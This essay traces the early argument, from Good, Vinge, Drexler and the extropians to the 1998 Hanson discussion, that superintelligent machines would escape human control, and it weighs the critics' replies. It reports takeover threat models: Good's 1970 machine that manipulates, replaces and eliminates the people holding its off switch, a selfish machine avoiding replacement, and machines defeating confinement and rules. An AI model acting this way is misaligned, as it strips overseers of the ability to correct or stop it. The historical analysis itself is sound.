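# Would superintelligent machines escape human control? The early transhumanist argument and its critics

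## The people, the writings and the argument in outline

The argument that superintelligent machines would escape human control took shape between the late 1950s and about 2001, in the writings of a few scientists, novelists and philosophers. Most of them had some link to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. A superintelligence is any mind much more capable than the best human minds across nearly all fields. These writers disagreed about whether anyone could build one, how quickly it would surpass its builders, and whether confinement, rules, laws or markets could control it. They also disagreed about tiny machines that copy themselves, which could spread out of control without being intelligent.

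People still cite these texts. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) refers to Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper and collects recent estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

### Good, Drexler and Vinge

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he suggested in 1951 that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it could do its own programming. He developed this remark into an argument in a 1965 paper, where he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".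 Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Good with the first clear statement of the hypothesis.

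Eric Drexler, an American engineer, came to the subject from manufacturing. The physicist Richard Feynman had proposed in a 1959 talk that machines might one day move matter about atom by atom. Drexler's technical paper of 1981 described a way to do this by redesigning proteins, the molecular machinery of living cells, to position reactive groups of atoms precisely. These machines would then be used to make better ones over several generations. His popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986 and introduced the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules under program control. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares it to an industrial robot. The assembler holds reactive molecules in position so that each chemical reaction happens where and when intended, and it follows a list of instructions much as a cell's ribosome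 does when building a protein. An assembler that can build copies of itself is a replicator.

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in the same year to prepare the world for this technology. According to the institute's own history of the book, artificial intelligence had a place in it from the start, mainly as automated engineering. A machine that can put atoms anywhere is of little use until a person or an AI works out which arrangements are worth making.

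Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, began to speak about a coming "singularity" in the 1980s and set the idea out at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the published paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he argued that the creation of superhuman intelligence would bring changes so great that earlier models of the future would have to be discarded. He used "the Singularity" to mean both that creation and the change that follows it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas his own concept centred on superhuman intelligence. The term's mathematical associations misled some readers. Vinge later explained that he had wanted the image of a place where a smooth, simple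 model breaks down, and had never meant that anything would become infinite.

### The extropians

The liveliest audience for these ideas was a group in California. Max More, a British philosopher born Max O'Connor, and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 while they were students at the University of Southern California. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*. The title was a made-up opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

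An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale in 1994. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the think tank IEET, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede people, and Drexler also spoke. The journalist Ed Regis attended, and his article for *Wired* that year made the group far better known. For the history of ideas, the email list probably mattered more than the conferences. Bostrom, who took part in these circles, recalls that many people first met transhumanist thinking through the list in the mid-1990s. He admits that the quality of the messages varied a great deal, but he thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print.

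Two attitudes united the group, and both bear on the question of control. One was optimism about technology. When McClellan (1995) profiled the extropians for the *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*, he talked with a man named Jay Prime Positive in a Los Angeles apartment about what sort of body the man would like after he had "uploaded" his mind, or transferred it to a computer. To upload a mind, someone would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, add computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful machine. Nobody knew how to do any of this. Uploading mattered to the debate because an upload might run much faster than a brain, so the first superhuman mind could be a former person.

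The other attitude was distrust of central authority. In *Order Without Orderers*, an essay for the magazine, More (1991) asked transhumanists to accept "spontaneous order", which arises without anyone planning it, as a constraint on how they pursued their aims. Bell and Taillandier (2024) show in *Cosmos-Politanism*, a scholarly history of transhumanist politics, that More criticised every formal political organisation, including libertarian parties. They report that some extropians would have kept a minimal state, but most wanted private firms to take over policing, defence and money, and a few hoped to settle the open sea or outer space, out of reach of governments. People with these politics would not have asked a state regulator to control superintelligent machines, so the remedies they discussed were mostly technical, or else relied on markets and private arrangements.

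That outlook was soon challenged. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views, and More himself later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in his list of principles. Bostrom later argued that states should coordinate to prevent disasters that could end humanity, and that this need could override national sovereignty.

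### The discussion of 1998

The best single record of the dispute is a written discussion organised by the economist Robin Hanson. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity were wide-ranging and rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He therefore invited 34 people to criticise only Vinge's ideas. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) set a limit of 1,500 words per comment. Good, Drexler, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were all invited, but none of them contributed.

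Thirteen people commented, including the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Bostrom, More, Hanson himself, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who was the most enthusiastic of them. Vinge replied to each of them. From 6 September 1998, the commentators, Vinge and anyone else who wanted to join debated for two weeks on the extropians' email list.

Hanson was not satisfied with the result. Halfway through the discussion, he wrote that many people expected large, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it (quoted in Yudkowsky, 1998, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*). In another message, he said that if Vinge would not defend his claims in detail, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not backed his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that a defence by a supporter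 should count too. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's own assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's.

Vinge had narrowed his position to two points that were easier to defend. He held that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list as *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge added that this left the shape of the world afterwards entirely open. Neither point entails that people lose control. That conclusion depends on the much longer chain of claims that Vinge defended in his 1993 paper. An anthology later reprinted eight of the comments from the exchange as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

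### The argument in six premises

Vinge's paper contains nearly all of the argument, though none of these writers laid it out as a numbered list. The argument divides naturally into six premises.

1. Superhuman machines are feasible, and soon. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by any of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.
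2. Such machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. This is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge adds a reason to expect speed. Natural selection has to try out every change in the real world, whereas people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster, and a quicker mind would gain a further advantage of the same sort.
3. Competition prevents a halt. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids the work only ensures that somebody else gets there first.
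4. Confinement fails. Confinement means keeping a powerful system closed off, physically or in its access to information, while using its answers. Vinge held that a mind much faster than its keepers would find a way out.
5. Built-in rules either fail or cost too much ability. Rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, and competition would then favour the unrestricted one.
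6. No outside institution can restrain the result. Vinge implies this more than he argues for it. He writes of a "runaway beyond any hope of control", which leaves no room for courts, markets or other machines to check a superintelligence that already exists.

If all six hold, people will no longer decide what happens to them, though they won't necessarily be harmed. Vinge thought extinction was possible, but he could also imagine people who stayed as they were being treated well.

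Outsiders attacked the premise of feasibility most. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against thinking machines, and even people who dismissed their arguments disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Vinge describes a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority believed that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that the Singularity might then never come.

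In 1998 Vinge again considered how the Singularity might fail to happen, this time because of software. One scenario in his replies was a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years or so. Under the Counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of software, S, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H. Since S = k log H, every doubling of H adds the same amount, k log 2, to S. Decades of exponential growth in hardware would then produce only slow, steady gains in what computers can do, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He said he would bet on the Counterpoint if engineers went on building large systems by deterministic methods, and on the Singularity if they turned to non-deterministic, biological ones.

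Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on data rather than program line by line. Their results also count in favour of the first premise. Klainerman cites a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 and a *Le Monde* report from a few days later, whose headline quotes the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research". This is only one field, and the definition of superintelligence requires nearly all fields, but the objection that machines could never do this kind of work has lost most of its force.

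The remaining premises depend on one another more than the list suggests. People who face a dangerous machine can decline to build it, lock it up, design it to behave, or rely on something outside it to keep it in check. The premises about competition, confinement, rules and institutions each remove one of these options. A critic who shows that any one option remains open has therefore answered the whole argument, provided that the option works for every builder and not only for a careful one. The premise about rules depends most on the others. Vinge objects that effective rules make a machine less able, but a builder without rivals could accept a less able machine. Slow improvement would not refute the argument by itself, but it would give people time to notice and repair mistakes. Vinge said in 1998 that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

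### The parallel argument about replicators

Drexler's worry about replicators has a similar structure but doesn't require a superior mind. Living cells show that molecular machines can build complicated things, including copies of themselves, so a replicator breaks no law of nature. In his argument, copying takes the place of self-improvement. If every replicator makes one copy of itself in each generation, a single escaped machine becomes 2ⁿ machines after n generations, for as long as materials and energy last. Drexler warned that such machines could outcompete real plants and bacteria and consume the living world, an outcome that became known as gray goo. As in Vinge's argument, competition drives development. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of the book, commercial and military rivalry will sooner or later produce the most powerful technologies, and a local ban would only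 drive the work underground or abroad.

Drexler proposed sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments and assemblers that can make only approved products, with a large consortium developing the core technology in the open. He was relying on confinement and built-in rules, the same measures that Vinge thought hopeless against a superintelligence. The two views are consistent, because a replicator does not plan or study its container for weaknesses. For the same reason, a safeguard's success with replicators is little evidence that it would work on a machine cleverer than its designers.

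The technologies might also arrive together. In 1998 Bostrom named superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important. Vinge agreed with him that nanotechnology alone would not bring a Singularity, because design problems would become too complex for unaided people and progress would level off.

### Critics inside the movement

Scholars of the period find no single doctrine. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, distinguishes three conceptions of the posthuman future in mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. Several of the best objections to the claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control came from people who expected superintelligence and looked forward to it. Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were near, but believed that people could confine them and use their results safely, while More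 accepted the idea of human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly lead to something far beyond it. Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would come to dominate people, given that people have never managed to dominate bacteria.

Vinge wrote in his replies that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind, but the commentators of 1998 largely accepted that this was possible and disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson on this point, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

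Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree but was wary of doing so. He pointed out that belief in a good and nearly inevitable outcome had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

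## What losing control meant: disobedience, dominance and unpredictability

People control a machine when they can decide what it does, and can change that decision while there is still time for the change to matter. The early writers seldom defined control, and they ran together at least five ways of losing it:

- A machine might disobey. In a scenario that Good published in 1970, a machine makes sure that nobody will ever switch it off.
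- A machine might be nobody's tool. Vinge thought that a superhuman machine would no more work for people than people work for rabbits.
- Machines might displace people by out-competing them. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people would in time find themselves "the inferior race", in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reprints.
- People might be unable to foresee what a machine will do. By 1960 a checkers program was already using tactics that its own programmer had not expected.
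- A machine might obey a bad master. It would do exactly as its owner told it, and other people would suffer.

Disobedience, dominance and unpredictability can each happen without the others. The checkers program surprised its programmer, but he could have unplugged it at any time. A dictator with a perfectly obedient machine has all the control he wants. Fixing one failure may even make another worse, since a machine that never disobeys is a more effective weapon for people who would misuse it.

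### Machines that obey and still do harm

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. Many people concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener answered with the example of checkers programs developed at IBM.

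Such a program rates each possible move by features of the game, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move. In the simplest case, it gives every feature f a weight w and picks the move with the highest total:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

With fixed weights, the program plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again. The learning version stops from time to time to review past games and look for the weights that best fit the games won, rather than those lost or drawn. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines had already escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

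That sounds like a large claim to rest on a board game, but Wiener's main concern was time. He thought that people could probably understand any machine they built sooner or later, though perhaps long after it had finished its task. A driver whose car is about to hit a wall gains nothing from working out a minute later what went wrong. His argument amounts to an inequality. If a machine needs time T to do serious damage, people keep control only when

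time to notice + time to understand + time to act < T.

A faster machine makes T smaller, and a machine that learns takes longer to understand. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has followed its instructions throughout. An off switch would not save him, because he would not know when to use it. Wiener compared the owner's position to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

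He also applied the argument to nuclear war. Programmers would have to train a machine on war games, because gaining enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could find a policy that won under those rules but destroyed the nation.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later in 1960. He argued that a machine has no will and does nothing until someone tells it how. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought this would remain true even if one machine designed a better one. He allowed a possible exception for neural networks, whose behaviour might be unpredictable, and therefore dangerous, because nobody would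 know their internal connections. But the networks of 1960 were far too small to worry him.

Samuel's argument is a good reply to the fear that a machine will spontaneously rebel, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, which could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. His exception has also become much more important than he expected, now that the leading AI systems are neural networks.

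The two men disagreed more directly about whether a very capable machine could remain a servant. Wiener compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and submissive. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he supposed that many educated Greek slaves had dominated less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison assumes that a machine, like a slave, has aims that its master did not give it, which is part of what Wiener needed to show. Samuel held that a machine has only the aims its programmers gave it, directly or indirectly.

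### Good and the docile machine

Good's earliest published view was closer to Samuel's hope than to Wiener's fear, although he saw higher stakes than either did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once machines could design better machines, they would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings," he wrote. He did not explain how to do this, but here he treats control as a matter of the machine's aims and does not mention guards or switches.

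Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good wrote that "properly 'motivated'" machines could give useful political and economic advice, and would have to, to make up for the problems they would create. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and their efficient robots would cause unemployment. He considered the objection that nothing can motivate a machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. He also foresaw a selfish machine that would refuse to design a better one to avoid being replaced. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

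Good also wanted the United Nations to end up in charge of a single machine, because several "futuristic oracles" might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join into one. He offered this as a possible route to world government, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

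The chapter is partly playful, but the summit conference exposes a gap in the plan. Good wanted to prevent a conflict between two superpowers, and in his story the machines prevent it by making the decision themselves, without either government agreeing to the merger. Any control the United Nations has over the resulting oracle depends on the oracle accepting the arrangement.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It later adds the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people who quote the passage leave the proviso out, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on the dangers of AI. Good thought the point deserved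 attention and, in the next sentences, which appear in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, remarked that it was curious how seldom people made it outside science fiction.

Barrat takes the proviso to mean that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn it from the machine. On that reading, the plan is circular. Builders can rely on the machine's advice about control only if it is already honest and cooperative, and by then they have solved most of the problem. The machine therefore has to be docile when it is built. The docility would also have to last. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If designers cannot guess how the next machine will work, they can hardly promise that it will be docile.

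For people who doubted that machines would stay docile, the obvious alternative was to cut off the electricity. Alan Turing, Good's colleague at Bletchley Park, had raised the idea in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then the species should feel greatly humbled. Minsky also distinguished power from standing in a passage reproduced in *The Mind of the Machine*. He wrote that the presence of intellectually superior beings would change human activities and aspirations "utterly", whether or not people kept some control.

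Turing was less hopeful in another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The two views are consistent only if the switch would eventually become useless.

Good described how that might happen in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). His machine recommends who should operate the switch instead of touching it. It suggests paying the operators well and picks older men who will not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It then has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as they watch that of politicians.

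The scenario is only a story, but a better switch would not fix the weakness it illustrates. For most of the story, the machine's only power is to give advice that people choose to follow. Each recommendation might look reasonable to whoever approves it, but together they remove everyone who would have been willing to switch the machine off. Good did not treat the outcome as certain. He proposed an association to study the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

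In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine for help, this time with ethics. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he pointed out that philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of their subject in 2,500 years, so a designer might struggle to specify what an ethical machine should do. He did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then having it solve the philosophical problems. This is circular in the same way as his 1965 suggestion that the machine could tell people how to keep it under control.

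Late in life Good became a pessimist. When he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society in 1998, he supplied a biographical note in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant and friend. In the note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He thought that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

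This is a few sentences in an unpublished note, so it should not carry too much weight. It is interesting mainly for the reason Good gives for expecting people to lose, which by 1998 was rivalry. In 1962 he had expected the rivalry between America and Russia to end in a friendly merger of their machines. He does not say in the note that a docile machine is impossible, or that he has found a flaw in the idea of giving machines the right aim.

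### Tools, rabbits and bacteria

Vinge had rejected the proviso for a different reason. He quoted Good's passage in his 1993 paper and objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. A tool serves its user's purposes, but a superhuman mind would have its own. On this view, Good misdescribed the relationship between people and the machine when he asked how to keep it under control.

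The comparison with rabbits is partly convincing, because rabbits have nothing to bargain with and cannot understand human plans well enough to obstruct them. But rabbits did not design people. If they had, and had been able to choose what people care about, people might be devoted to the welfare of rabbits. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would keep its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. The analogy therefore fits a machine whose purposes its builders did not choose, or chose badly, much better than it fits superhuman machines in general.

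Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, questioned a different assumption in the discussion that Hanson organised, namely that superintelligent machines with purposes of their own would necessarily take over. Nielsen defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of all the areas in which people regard their own dominance as important, and a "Limited AI" as one that leaves people in charge of at least some of them. Nielsen argued that very intelligent beings may lack the desire or the ability to run other people's lives, and gave the example of Feynman, who never ran for president.

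Nielsen's more extreme example was bacteria. People and bacteria each have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and they mostly occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might likewise want a niche that people do not use, and so have little reason to compete with people for resources. The two sides might even benefit from each other. People have harnessed the mould *Penicillium*, for example, though Nielsen suggested that the mould may be the one that has harnessed people.

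Vinge liked the example and agreed that bacteria really are undominated. He thought people and superhumans might likewise share the same territory, and that people might not even recognise the newcomers as intelligent, taking them for another force of nature. The best location for a superintelligence could be somewhere no person would want to live, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He then added a qualification that considerably weakens the argument. Even if the most capable minds left, "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in human territory, and they would be quite capable enough to cause trouble.

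The analogy has another weakness, which Vinge did not mention. Bacteria have survived human beings because they exist in enormous numbers, multiply quickly and evolve resistance to antibiotics. People have none of these advantages, and larger animals that share our habitats have often done badly. Bacteria also do not control human beings in any useful sense, so people in their position would have avoided extermination without keeping control of the machines.

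People could also lose dominance without machines seizing it, which Nielsen's definition leaves out. Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines merely as clever as people would have "enormous advantages in competitive situations". When one firm replaces its managers with cheaper machines and another copies it, no machine has rebelled. If enough owners, voters and officials made such choices, people could lose their influence over one area after another, even if every machine followed its orders and had no interest in dominating anyone.

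The novelist Gregory Benford raised a more practical obstacle to dominance in the same discussion. He argued that any minds that quickly surpassed humanity would still need electricity, hardware and physical safety, and would depend for these on the people they had left behind, many of whom would be angry. Vinge replied that the machines would probably soon build an infrastructure of their own. Neither of them estimated how long that would take, which matters because people have something to bargain with for as long as the machines depend on human power stations and repair crews.

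Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, discussed a different fear, that one group of people would use superintelligent machines to dominate everyone else. Some participants in the debates believed that superintelligence or nanotechnology would give its first owner practically unlimited power over all others. Sandberg argued that this could happen only if no other technology, including simple hiding and infiltration, could stop the owner. The owner would also need a long enough lead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, a way to detect attempts to do so, and the willingness to use this power against desperate people who might strike back irrationally. The United States did not meet these conditions with nuclear weapons, and Sandberg doubted that anyone would meet them with superintelligence, because he expected competing groups and early prototypes.

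His argument weakens if one group pulls ahead very quickly, since competitors help only when they are close behind. It still shows that the danger of one group gaining dominance is largely separate from the danger of disobedience, because an off switch, docility and a goal of service all help whoever owns the machine. Good's plan to put the oracle under the United Nations at least addressed who would give the orders.

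### The opaque wall and the goldfish

Vinge often treated the loss of control and the loss of foresight as the same thing. He wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which things would be "completely unknowable", and compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Julius Lukasiewicz had already written in 1974 that a merely intelligent man could hardly hope to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, though he could not resist speculating. Vinge also gave reasons why posthumans might be hard to understand. Superhuman minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves, or communicate so freely that the boundary between one self and another kept moving. Ideas that depend on separate, lasting individuals, including many ideas of good and evil, might then no longer apply.

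Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that no mind can understand one more than a step or so above it. According to Hanson, goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have a general language in which to state and explain almost any idea. He saw a sharp divide between systems that can express a wide range of claims and those that cannot, and he placed people in the first group. Groups also understand things that no single member does. If the best account of a new kind of mind needed new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to doubt that people could develop them or that someone could explain them.

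Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure that any computer can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to do the same, at least with pencil and paper. If so, the gap between a person and a superintelligence is like the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. For a superintelligence to be truly incomprehensible to people, the gap would have to be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch. Sullivan acknowledged that if he was wrong, he might never find out.

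Both arguments establish less than they may appear to. A person with unlimited paper could in principle follow every step of a superhuman plan, but doing so might take a million years. Sullivan recognized this, and did not deny that beings who think a thousand times faster could arise and "swamp us all".

Hal Finney, a programmer on the extropians' list, replied by taking the insulting comparison with insects seriously. Insects don't understand people, but they behave as if they had a crude model of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, and its model of people as possible threats is correct as far as it goes, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long done well alongside people, and each can predict the few facts about people that matter to it. Finney thought that people might similarly reach some simple, accurate conclusions about posthumans.

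Bostrom objected that if nothing can be known about the world after superintelligence, no one can expect anything they do now to make it better, so there is no reason to try. Someone who believes the future is completely unknowable also can't claim that people will lose control, because they have no grounds for predicting that machines will dominate, or even that they won't be docile. Bostrom thought some predictions were possible. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, for example, and thought one could predict a good deal about what it would do from its values.

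Nielsen argued that an event is predictable if a person can give some outcomes a higher probability than others, even without being certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made a Clinton victory very likely. Nielsen also pointed to things that even a Dominant AI could not do. Relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Researchers proved the limit on copying in 1982 from facts known since the 1920s, so people may discover further limits on superintelligence without new physics.

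In 1998 Vinge retreated to a narrower position, replacing "completely unknowable" with "qualitatively less understandable". His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had begun to imagine a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's. It would draw on a vast unconscious organisation and would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. He also said that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhumans would be like would be "a matter of life and death". Such speculation would be pointless if superhumans were completely unknowable. Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to the new wording and moved on to Vinge's claims about timing.

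### How much prediction control requires

The milder claim still leaves a different problem for anyone who hopes to control such machines. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", yet he thought that people could keep it under control if it was docile. These views are consistent, as his 1962 example of a homing missile illustrates. Nobody can predict the missile's path, because that depends on how the target dodges, but everyone can see what it is aimed at. Similarly, a hospital could use a machine whose discoveries nobody foresaw, provided that the hospital could predict that the machine would stop when told to and would not carry out a treatment without permission.

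So the builders of a superintelligence need to predict how it will respond when they try to correct it, but not what ideas it will have. Finney's insects cannot make this kind of prediction about people. A cockroach can anticipate a descending shoe and run away, but it cannot make a person put the shoe down. Simple predictions like the cockroach's might help people live alongside superhuman minds, but they would not give people control over those minds.

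The predictions also have to be made in time. Sullivan's beings think a thousand times faster than people, so while a committee spends one day considering what such a mind has done, the mind has the equivalent of nearly three years to plan its next move. The committee might eventually understand everything and still fail Wiener's inequality by a wide margin. Hanson's and Sullivan's arguments show at most that the time to understand is finite. The defence would have to come from slowing the machine, restricting what it can do before anyone has checked, or giving it aims that make delay harmless.

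In Good's 1970 scenario, the machine escapes by influencing its operators. An engineer could test its off switch every morning and correctly predict that it would work the next day, but he would also have to predict how the machine's advice would affect the people who are supposed to press the switch.

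## Whether machines would improve themselves too fast to follow

A machine that kept improving itself would make Wiener's inequality harder to satisfy, because people would need longer to understand it and it could do damage sooner. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is short enough to set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
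2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design something more intelligent than itself. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to improve its own design, since it is a better designer than they are. But this supports only one round of improvement. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't establish how big each improvement is, how long it takes, or how many rounds there are before the improvements run out.

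In his 1962 chapter, Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby's brain and only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would probably cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than one matching an ordinary baby. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe progress far faster than any before it in science, though not necessarily within days.

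He also considered how the plan might fail. A brain with too many neurons might face insurmountable problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do when they grow too large. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he thought the main hope of an explosion would be specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way past it. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but gave no calculation.

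### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge expected machines to improve quickly because he saw thinking ahead as a kind of simulation, which machines can run faster than brains. In 1998 he restated his comparison with natural selection for Bostrom, in a passage that Hanson quoted on the extropians' list. He added that people were already building computers with this speed advantage, and he thought the resulting speedup would look almost vertical to anyone used to the human pace. Hal Finney added that the machines' simulations could also be larger and more detailed. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could examine billions of positions without making a mistake.

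In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined that the decisive step might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that "all our previous models were catatonic!" He wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, later. Writers came to distinguish a hard takeoff, which lasts hours to months, from a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades. In a talk, Vinge (2005) suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. After a soft one, people might still argue about when it had begun.

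Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, and strong superhumanity is one that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly thought not, although a dog might do better if someone first cleverly rewired its mind. An uploaded person on a fast computer would be only weakly superhuman. In the message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge wrote that such people "would not become much greater within themselves".

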